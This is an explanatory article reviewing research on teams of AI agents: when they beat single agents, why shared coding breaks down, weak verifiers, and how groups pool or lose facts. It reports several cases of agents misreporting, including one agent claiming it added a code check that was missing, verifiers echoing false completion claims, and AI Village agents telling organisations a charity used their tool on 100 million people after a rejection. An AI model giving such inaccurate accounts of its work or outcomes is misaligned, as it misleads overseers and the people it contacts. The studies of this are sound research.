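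Single agents used fewer tokens than teams, since the limit was only a maximum. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 200 to 300 tokens of visible reasoning when working alone and about twice as many in a chain of agents. On one set of 1,175 questions, both arrangements were right on 265, only the single agent on 124, and only the chain on 72. Choosing the right answer whenever either arrangement had found it would have raised accuracy from the single agent's 33% to 39%. The chain's reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and other entities. This sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed, but more often it led the chain away from the right one.

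The theory allows for an exception when a model makes poor use of a long or messy context. The information it can use is then less than C, and a team that filters the material in stages may do better. To test this, the researchers damaged the text given to one open model, Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the chain. The two were close at 50%, and the chain was clearly better at 70%. Masking the tokens had a similar effect. But when the researchers added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. The evidence for an exception is therefore stronger for text this badly corrupted, which is rare in practice, than for text that is merely long.

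### Splitting a puzzle in two

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the loss more directly. They wrote 32 types of puzzle that most models could solve alone, such as finding a path through a grid or assigning items under a set of constraints. They then split each puzzle so that neither half was enough to determine the answer. In one condition, a single agent got the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. In the other, two copies of the same model got half each and could exchange up to 50 messages. The collaboration tax is the single agent's score minus the pair's score, averaged over 50 runs of each.

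All 11 models did worse together than alone. The weakest lost about half of their solo success, and stronger models lost less. The loss was always largest on spatial puzzles, smaller on questions about relationships and smallest on constraint puzzles. Pairing a weak model with a strong one gave worse results than pairing two strong ones. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93, and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35. A pair with one of each scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which went first.

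These losses arose because the agents failed to use information that was available to them. The data processing inequality can't explain the losses, since each agent could have given its partner the entire puzzle by copying its whole half into its first message. Instructions to ask for missing facts, combine both halves and recompute the answer recovered about 38% of the loss.

This experiment tested how much agents lose when information is split between them, and it did not keep the number of tokens equal. It gives a good reason not to split a problem that one agent could hold in full. But when the halves belong to different companies that won't share their data, no single agent can have all the information. A similar loss occurs outside artificial puzzles. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, whose Stanford group tested coding agents in pairs, reports that the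 best agents lost nearly half their capability when they shared the work.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task on which a large team did well. The company gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them could post to a shared forum and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned part of the code to search.

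With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. But roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories, which the independent agents had been told to search. Counting only the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token. Dividing half of the swarm's finds by all of its tokens gives about 4.9 per million, still somewhat higher than 3.2, but much of that difference could be chance because the independent agents found only 21 flaws.

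The two methods were about equally efficient when searching the same code, which makes sense because both used the same model to read the same files. The swarm's main advantage was that it could choose where to search. Its agents moved to places where flaws seemed easy to find, built tools for themselves and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic didn't report a test of independent agents with the same freedom to choose, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the forum.

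Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary. The overlap is small partly because half of the flaws the swarm found were in code that the independent agents weren't assigned to search, and partly because the independent agents found only 21 flaws in total. The swarm found 12 of those 21, or 57%. The independent search therefore added nine flaws to the swarm's 266, while the swarm added 254 to the independent agents' 21.

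The same method worked much less well with a weaker model. A swarm using Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

### Teams that prove theorems

Mathematical proof is another search in which a team can try many approaches. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a team organised in phases solved 78%.

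Lattimer and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call idea basins. Agents that talk to each other tend to settle early on one line of reasoning and stay with it, even if it leads nowhere. The phased system first explores alternatives and then has a team check each promising answer, which gives it some of the variety of independent agents along with the error-checking of a group.

The three arrangements solved 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems. The difference between 8 and 18 is large, but much of each five-problem difference could be due to chance. All three arrangements also used several agents, so the percentages do not directly show how a single agent with the full token budget would have done. They are better evidence that how a team is organised affects its results. In another test, Lattimer and colleagues compared ten agents working as one group with the same ten split into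 separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 percentage points higher, but which structure was better depended on the task.

The largest published example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, its agents proved that a flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in finite time. This resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They took 88 hours, sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

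OpenAI's researchers did part of the organising. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that flows can break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an external force, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

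OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a single agent, and the new internal model it used was much stronger than any it had released. A very large team can solve a famous open problem, but it's unclear how much of the success was due to the team and how much to the model.

However, a single agent with the same budget would hardly have been practical. If 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, one agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years. Virani argues that saving time is the main reason to use teams. A comparison based on equal tokens leaves out this benefit, since an answer after four days counts the same as one after a century.

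### Searches and assemblies

Much depends on whether a team needs one of its agents to succeed or all of them. If 45 agents each have an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or about 90%. A failed attempt in such a search usually wastes only its tokens, as long as there is a reliable way to recognise a success. Anthropic's swarm used the arbiter for this, and OpenAI's agents used Lean, a program that checks proofs. When agents each write one part of a program, one bad part can spoil the rest. If there are 45 parts and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that every part is right is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%.

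The 90% estimate is optimistic for copies of one model, which tend to miss the same things. One agent could also make the 45 attempts in sequence for the same number of tokens. A team whose members all repeat the same search should therefore finish sooner but do no better per token, which fits Anthropic's result for the core code. To do better per token, a team's members have to search different places or pursue different ideas.

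Whether a team does better than one agent depends more on how cleanly the task divides than on how hard it is for one agent. Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench were almost equally hard for one agent, with success rates of 35% and 34%, but an orchestrator raised the success rate by 81% on the first and lowered it by 19% on the second. Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1. Teams gained most on Finance Agent and lost most on PlanCraft, although the two had similar scores of 0.41 and 0.42. The workers in Finance Agent could finish their parts without waiting for each other, while each step in PlanCraft depended on the one before.

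The studies also differ greatly in scale. Trials in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens, and Tran and Kiela's highest limit was 10,000, while Anthropic's swarm used 27 million. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, ten times what a whole team used in an average trial of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study. With budgets as small as those in the two controlled studies, a few messages take up a large share of the tokens, and one agent can easily keep everything in its context. One agent can't do that with billions of tokens, and neither controlled study tested whether it would still match a team at that scale.

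## Why does shared work break down when each agent is competent?

When several agents build one program, each can do its part correctly and the program can still fail because the parts don't fit together. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. They paired change requests for the same program, keeping only pairs that a single program could satisfy. Then they gave both requests to one agent, or one request to each of two agents.

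In some pairs, the two changes must share an interface, the agreed way for one piece of code to use another. For example, one agent writes a function that returns a list, while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, in which every result has a label. Both choices are reasonable, and the changes merge into one program without warning, but the program doesn't work. In other pairs, both requests affect the same code. If one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants descending order as an option, each agent may replace the sorting command with one that meets only its own request, although a single command could meet both.

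The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8. Cost is the price-weighted token count in same-code tasks, relative to one agent given both requests.

| Arrangement | Same code | Shared interface | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with both requests and two helpers | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
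| Two agents at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two agents at once, free to exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two agents at once, each also given the other's request | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |
| One agent after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

The researchers read every failed run from the single agent and from the agents working at the same time. When the single agent failed, it had nearly always implemented a request wrongly. In 58% of the failures where two agents worked on the same code, each half passed its own tests but no way of combining them passed. In 53% of failures on the shared-interface tasks, the halves merged cleanly but then broke because they used different names, function inputs or data formats. Six pairings of open models with coding tools showed the same drop.

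The 16% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers discarded same-code pairs whose reference solutions could simply be merged. The comparison with a single agent, which solved 62% of the same pairs, is more informative.

Agents also have trouble when they know about each other and can talk. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the detailed report on the Stanford tests of paired coding agents, used 652 tasks of a similar kind. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, against roughly 50% for one agent doing both jobs. Messages reduced the number of conflicting edits but did not measurably increase success. In one run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. Its partner was working in a separate copy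 of the code and could not verify the report.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in the other 26% the agents communicated badly, for instance by leaving a direct question unanswered. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four, which suggests that larger groups do worse.

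### Fourteen kinds of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures in 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, including ChatDev, MetaGPT and a successor to AutoGen. Their classification, MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), has 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure modes | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 44% |
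| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 32% |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little; checking wrongly | 24% |

In an example from the first group, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", but the agents wrote one that takes pairs of coordinates.

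In an example of the second group, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in to an account but gave it the wrong kind of username. The phone agent had read that the username had to be a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed, and the supervisor didn't ask why. They kept trying until the task failed, although one sentence from the phone agent would have solved the problem.

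Chess also provides an example of the third group. ChatDev's reviewing agents checked that a chess program compiled, meaning that it could be translated into a form the computer can run, but not that it followed the rules of chess. They approved the program with errors that appeared only during play.

Cemri and colleagues reported an agreement of 0.88 between human annotators, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

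κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people give the same label 94% of the time and would do so 50% of the time by chance, κ is 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88. A κ of 0.88 is high, but this one comes from only 15 transcripts. OpenAI's o1 model assigned most of the labels in the full collection, so the percentages in the table depend on both the definitions and how o1 applied them.

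The transcripts also came from models that are now old (versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama). MAST describes the failures in a transcript but doesn't show that teamwork caused them, since a single agent can also disobey its instructions, repeat steps or stop too early.

Later researchers found that the frequency of each failure mode depends heavily on the system. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that ignored input and incorrect verification were the dominant errors in failed runs. Ignored input had accounted for only about 2% of failures in the original MAST data. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the original teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the failure modes (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) require such a shared process,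 so they do not arise when each agent has its own context.

MAST also leaves out many failures that developers encounter. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted problems that developers reported on GitHub into 65 types. About 63% of the reports belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST divides problems of coordination between agents more finely.

### Eighty agents build a game

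The studies by Mediratta and Khatua and their colleagues mostly tested pairs of agents making small changes to existing programs. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on swarms of 10 to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building a new program, a text-based fantasy game played in a web browser. The agents had virtual machines and a forum, as in Anthropic's search for software flaws, plus a shared code repository.

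Anthropic tried three prompts. One told the agents to form teams and work together, and another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all three produced bad games that ran at the wrong speed for human players and had baffling interfaces.

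The swarms differed more in how they combined their work. Anthropic measured the fraction of pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a program's main version) that the agents had merged into that version by the end.

Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, this is the proportion that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is the average across its files, weighted by the proportion of each file the agent wrote. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, its code sharing is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second, so its overall score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A score of zero means that no other agent wrote any part of its files.

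Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but merged few of their changes. With 80 agents, Sonnet opened 876 pull requests and Opus opened 980, and both left most of them open. The agents often proposed conflicting changes and then abandoned them. As the swarms grew, the fraction of pull requests they merged fell steeply for both models.

Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview agents merged most of their pull requests, mainly because the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files, which left little opportunity for conflicts. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

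Anthropic treats Sonnet 5's pattern as the best coordination of the three, but neither measure assesses the quality of the software. Human programmers often give files separate owners on purpose, so a low sharing score could reflect sensible design. A merged change can also be bad. Sonnet 5's swarms worked together more, but their games were also poor.

The differences show that coordination depends on the model as well as the prompt. Coordination doesn't simply follow general ability. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.8 at finding software flaws, but on the game both kept mostly to their own files.

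### Checkers that approve failing work

A common safeguard is to have one agent check another's work. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three roles. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit the program. An executor edits and tests the program but sees only a short brief, so it depends on the planner for the details. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's results and decides whether to approve the work.

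Most teams rely on the prompt alone to keep each agent in its role. TeamBench runs each agent in a separate container, where the operating system blocks access to files and tools outside that role. A separate grading program then tests the finished work against fixed criteria.

Verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that failed the grader and rejected fewer than 19% of those that passed. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that a submission would pass. Suppose 40% of submissions pass the grader. If the verifier approves 81% of those and 49% of the rest, about 52% of approved submissions pass. Even if it approved every passing submission, the figure would only be about 58%.

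The 49% rate counts only cases where the verifier gave a verdict. The verifier gave no verdict in another 942 cases, and counting those as not approved lowers the rate to 22%. The rate also varied by model, from 36% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 77% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 60%. These are small, cheap models, and stronger ones may check more carefully.

Kim and colleagues examined 384 of the wrong approvals. Some verifiers approved without looking at the executor's results, some repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete, and others edited the program themselves instead of judging it.

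When the operating system enforced the roles by controlling access, verifiers' attempts to edit the code fell from 256 to 72, but the teams' success rates did not change detectably. So enforced permissions stop verifiers from doing the programmer's job, but don't make them good at checking the code.

The evidence is mixed on whether a team does better without a verifier. Kim and colleagues found that removing it raised the average partial score by 5.5 points on 155 tasks, but they tested this with Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest rate of wrong approvals. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed released runs of six models on 28 tasks and found that complete passes fell by 11 to 12 points without a verifier. It also found that most of the team's apparent lead over a fully informed single agent came from single agents failing to write the required sign-off.

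Some information was lost before the verifier had anything to check. The planner's messages contained 79% of the key terms in the requirements, but the executor's commands and their results contained only 24%. The 24% figure understates what got through, since an executor can follow a requirement without repeating its wording.

Kim and colleagues also ran 40 sessions with people. In teams of three people, only 4 of 32 survey responses named missed verification as a cause of failure. People paired with two agents took a median of three minutes, and 16 of 17 approved the result. The samples are small, but adding a human checker does not seem to solve the problem reliably if that person trusts the agents.

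### Weeks in the AI Village

Laboratory tests usually end within hours, but the AI Village, launched by the research initiative AI Digest, has run for more than a year. It shows what can happen when agents depend on each other's old records. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes 27 agents working eight hours a day. They have their own computers, a group chat and email, and pursue each goal for one to three weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and summarises the file when it gets too long.

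During a project to reduce poverty, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded it as evidence that the tool was useful, and saved a note to mention this in future messages. By the end, they were telling other organisations that Heifer was using the tool to check over 100 million people. Each agent could build on an earlier summary that no longer included the original reply, so no agent needed to invent the whole story at once.

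Shared plans could grow in a similar way. When the agents considered asking people to do tasks in the physical world, one suggested a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes they had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and a schedule covering 24 time zones. Each addition seemed reasonable given the previous ones, but together they made the project impossible.

These episodes are weaker evidence than the experiments because the Village has no comparison group, and its models and goals change over time. Kozobarich chose memorable incidents and doesn't report how often similar work went well. A single agent with the same memory system might also have inflated the Heifer reply. The Village is more useful for finding problems to test than for estimating how common they are.

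### Specifications, ownership and turns

Clearer instructions may help somewhat. Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role instructions in ChatDev and raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Another version, whose workflow ended only when a senior agent confirmed that the reviews had been satisfied, reached 40.6%. These rates correspond to 8, 11 and 13 tasks, so chance could explain the differences, and even the best version failed on most tasks.

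Mediratta and colleagues had a larger effect when they gave each agent its partner's request word for word and told the two to solve both problems together. The agents then succeeded on 56% of same-code tasks, compared with 20% when they could exchange messages but started with only their own request. The pair cost almost three times as much as one agent given both requests, which did slightly better. An orchestrator with both requests was cheaper than the pair and reached 58%. With the open models, though, orchestrators averaged 46%, compared with 60% for one agent working alone.

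Explicit ownership of parts of the code can keep agents from editing the same lines. Khatua and colleagues found conflicts in 29% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, and in 51% of other runs. Successful agents also named specific files and line numbers more often. The researchers did not assign agents to plan early, so part of the difference may come from easier tasks or more careful agents.

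Agents can own separate lines and still write code that doesn't work together. In one run, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. Dividing the lines also helps little when both requests require changes to the same command. Some of the agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study avoided the disputed code, which left a request unfulfilled.

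Taking turns worked much better. When the second agent started from the first one's finished work, success on same-code tasks rose from 16% to 54% at almost the same cost. The main risk is that the second agent overwrites the first one's work, which happened in 23% of these handoffs. Showing agents the history of earlier edits raised overwriting from 15% to 30% of handoffs across both kinds of task, apparently because agents mistook edits under another agent's name for failed attempts at their own task. Taking turns also loses the time saved by working in parallel.

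Running the program is a more reliable independent check than asking another agent for its opinion, but the check has to cover the combined program. A single agent with the tests for both requests solved 98% of the same-code tasks. Two agents working at once, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%. Each agent could confirm that its own half worked, but neither could test the halves together before it finished.

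## Can a group use what only one member knows?

A group choosing between two job candidates or suppliers can't test its choice the way two agents can test a program by running the halves they each wrote. It has to judge from what its members know, and sometimes each member has a different piece of the decisive evidence.

Suppose four agents must choose between options A and B. All four know the same three points for A, and each also knows one point for B that the others don't. If every point has equal weight, A looks better to each agent, by three points to one. But together the group has three points for A and four for B, so B is the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, in which the facts that all members share favour the wrong option and the facts that only one member knows favour the right one.

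If the agents vote before talking, A wins 4 to 0, because the vote in effect counts each shared point four times. Giving more weight to confident voters doesn't solve this. In an example from *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, three jurors know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different exonerating one. Each leans towards guilty, so a weighted vote convicts, although the group has more evidence for innocence.

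Discussion helps only if the agents reveal nearly all their private points. An agent that hears two of the other three points for B sees a 3–3 tie, and B leads only once the agent hears the third. If each agent independently reveals its private point with probability 0.8, all four are revealed only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. Shared points are also more likely to be mentioned. If each agent mentions one of its four points at random, a particular shared point has a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% chance of being mentioned, compared with 25% for a particular private one.

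People find these problems hard too. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 review of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that groups were eight times less likely to choose the best option under a hidden profile than when every member had all the facts. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that shared facts come up more often than private ones, and that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups disclosed an average of 1.7 private facts about the right candidate without help, and 2.3 when a language model facilitated the whole group's discussion.

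### Groups of language models

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments or two properties. The agents talked and then voted, and a group succeeded if most votes went to the better option. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 succeeded about 85% of the time, while groups running the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

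Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so the gap between Mythos 5 and the rest is far too large to be due to chance. The other models did very badly. For comparison, if all four agents had voted by tossing coins, the better option would have won a majority 5/16, or 31%, of the time.

Anthropic compares this to the human pattern of never mentioning private facts, or not pressing them once a consensus has formed. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) compared the two directly in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, giving three tasks to both people and GPT-4.1 agents.

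| | Hidden profile, before discussion | Hidden profile, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

The model did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when the group had to pool them. Discussion closed 54% of the gap for people and 31% for the agents. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, most of them from 2025, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best groups, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67%. Li and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict how well its groups did. Anthropic found that performance rose with the model's intelligence, but tested only its own models.

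One task shows why an agent may not realise that its fact matters. A town has to evacuate to one of three places, and the shared facts make two look attractive, one across a bridge and the other through a tunnel. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they do. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel and that a massive fire is blocking the truck.

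Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to combine them. They used 18 tasks and changed how the discussion worked.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4% | 17% |
| A separate agent summarises every round | 24% | 71% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts and doubts, then a decision | 80% | 73% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 93% | 98% |

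Both models could combine the facts almost perfectly once they had them, so the main problem was getting the facts into the discussion. Telling the agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 47% on the three original tasks. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy was 23% after 15 rounds and 13% after 20, though with so few tasks the drop may be due to chance.

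Larger groups also gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points with three agents but less than one point with seven. The tasks differed between group sizes, and the largest groups had only five tasks, so some of this decline may come from the tasks.

Posting every fact is easy when each agent has a few sentences, but not when each has a long contract. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built decisions from legal, financial, medical and software documents and identified a minimal set of facts that each decision required. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the agents first had to find the facts in their documents.

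Extra messages can also do harm. In one test on tax questions, some agents had documents with none of the key facts but still contributed to the discussion. Deleting their messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21% to 69%. Telling agents to share everything therefore works best when they have little irrelevant material.

Training may help agents learn what to share. Park and colleagues trained a small open model on team decisions in finance, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. On new problems with larger teams, the model's score rose from 26% to 41%, and the proportion of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%.

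### Compromising with the expert

Sometimes one member knows most of what the group needs. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether teams of four agents could match their best member. Their two definitions of "expert" lead to quite different conclusions.

The first definition comes from exercises that psychologists use with people. The team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. The expert was an agent that had the official reasoning from NASA or the US Coast Guard. The error is the sum of the distances between each item's place in the team's ranking and its correct place, so an item ranked third that should be first adds 2. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are small, old models.

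| | Error, Moon | Error, yacht |
|---|---|---|
| The expert alone | 15.0 | 21.4 |
| Team of four experts | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Team with one expert, unnamed | 25.1 | 31.8 |
| Team with one expert, named | 25.4 | 30.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion by itself wasn't the problem. Naming the expert made almost no difference, even when the others were also prompted to adopt its ranking and avoid averaging. Pappu and colleagues conclude that the teams mainly struggled to use the expert's knowledge, not to identify the expert. The results show that a team can know who the expert is and still not defer enough, but they don't show that teams could identify the expert without being told.

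Naming experts did help in a third exercise, a hidden profile about candidates for student president. When each agent was the expert on one candidate, the team's error was 66% higher than that of one agent with all the information. When the researchers named the experts, the gap fell to 17%.

In the transcripts, agents compromised with the expert instead of deferring. In the Moon exercise, an expert argued against ranking a portable heater higher, because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their spacesuits controlled temperature. Another agent called these points valid, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more did significantly worse relative to the expert, and teams that deferred more did better. These are only correlations, but telling agents to copy the expert exactly also cut the error in the Moon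 exercise from 23.2 to 16.8. The expert alone still did better, at 13.6.

Under the second definition, the expert on each question was whichever member got it right. Pappu and colleagues had teams of different models answer 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, and compared each team with a hypothetical selector that always picks a right answer if any member has one. The teams' losses ranged from 6.3% to 41.1% relative to the selector's score. The largest was on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, where the team scored 28.0% and the selector 47.5%.

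No real team could be expected to match this selector, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If four agents guess at random on a question with ten options, at least one is right 34% of the time. The best single model is a fairer comparison. It scored 29.0% on the same exam, one point above the team. Teams were within two points of their best model on four of the five benchmarks and 10.5 points behind on the fifth, which tested mathematics.

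The 41.1% loss comes from teams that did not know who the expert was, although the article's conclusion also applies it to teams that did. When the researchers named the expert for each question, the loss on that exam fell to 24%, and teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. In practice, though, nobody can name a different expert for every question.

Pappu and colleagues say that human teams, unlike their agents, reliably match an expert once they know who it is. But *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* cites numerous studies in which human groups did worse than their best member, and describes pairs of people with unequal ability who did worse together than the better one did alone.

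### Discussions that settle on a wrong answer

A group can also lose a right answer after a member has given it. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested agents on 7,300 tasks in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. In most of the tests, the agents debated for up to five rounds and stated their confidence in each answer. The researchers classified the errors in 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer after more than one round. The agents used small and mid-sized open-weight (downloadable) models, which are far weaker than the best current ones.

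In the first round, most errors were made by individual agents, such as misreading the question. Consensus errors rose in the second round, just after the agents had seen each other's answers. For instance, some agents changed their answer because the others agreed, without checking whether they were right. In later rounds, agents more often failed to correct earlier mistakes.

Pitre and colleagues compared the failures with 500 discussions that ended correctly. Reasoning errors were equally common in both, at 35%. But in 60% of the failed discussions and 8% of the successful ones, the agents kept a wrong framing of the problem after a correction or a better framing had appeared. The agents agreed prematurely in 71% of failures and 20% of successes.

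These contrasts probably overstate the importance of discussion errors. The first is partly true by definition, because a group that misunderstands the question to the end will rarely answer it correctly. The researchers also used a language model to label the errors. Its instructions for failed discussions were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successful discussions did not reveal the outcome.

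Overall, discussion corrected more answers than it spoiled. The initial majority was right in 39% of discussions on the six non-coding datasets, and the final answer was right in 56%. However, when only a minority started with the right answer, the group rejected that answer more than twice as often as it adopted it. Confidence was a poor indicator of who was right. Agents' average confidence rose by 10.5 points to 89% in discussions that ended wrong, and by 5.5 points to 93% in those that ended right.

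Giving the agents evidence helped most. On questions that require linking several facts, letting agents look up relevant text (retrieval) cut failures from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven brought no significant gain. Reasoning errors became less common, but larger groups overrode correct minorities more often.

### When the lone source is lying

In all these cases, the group would have done better to take a lone member more seriously. The opposite error is to trust a lone member who is lying. Anthropic tested for this error with one listener and four scripted scouts. The listener makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. Each scout reports on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. The listener isn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie eventually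 contradicts an honest report.

Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple rules. One averages all the reports, and the other excludes a scout as soon as two others have contradicted it. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

Lies are harder to detect when few agents can contradict them. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents different parts of a story in which characters move an object, and asked where the object ended up. Every agent had to testify before three rounds of discussion. A majority settled on the right place in 72.5% of groups when all the agents were honest, but in only 14.2% when one of the two agents that had seen the last move lied. The models were GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5,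 with reasoning set to low or switched off, so they might do better with more reasoning.

A lie continued to mislead the group after the liar had left. In a test with GPT-5.5, the key witness testified and then left the discussion. The remaining agents found the right place in 93 of 120 stories when the witness had reported nothing useful, but in 37 when it had lied. Some of the lies may have been impossible to refute. In a third of the stories, the liar invented an extra move after the real last one, and an honest agent that had already left the room could not rule this out.

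Pappu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a saboteur arguing for the worst possible ranking hardly affected their teams. They suggest that the teams' habit of compromise, which weakens an expert's influence, also weakens the influence of bad advice. The results are compatible because the other agents could judge one deceiver's claims for themselves but not the other's. Any agent can judge from general knowledge whether oxygen is useful on the Moon, but only a witness knows where somebody put an object. Averaging opinions protects a group much better against a bad argument than against a false report that nobody else can check.

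### Why general scepticism cannot cure both errors

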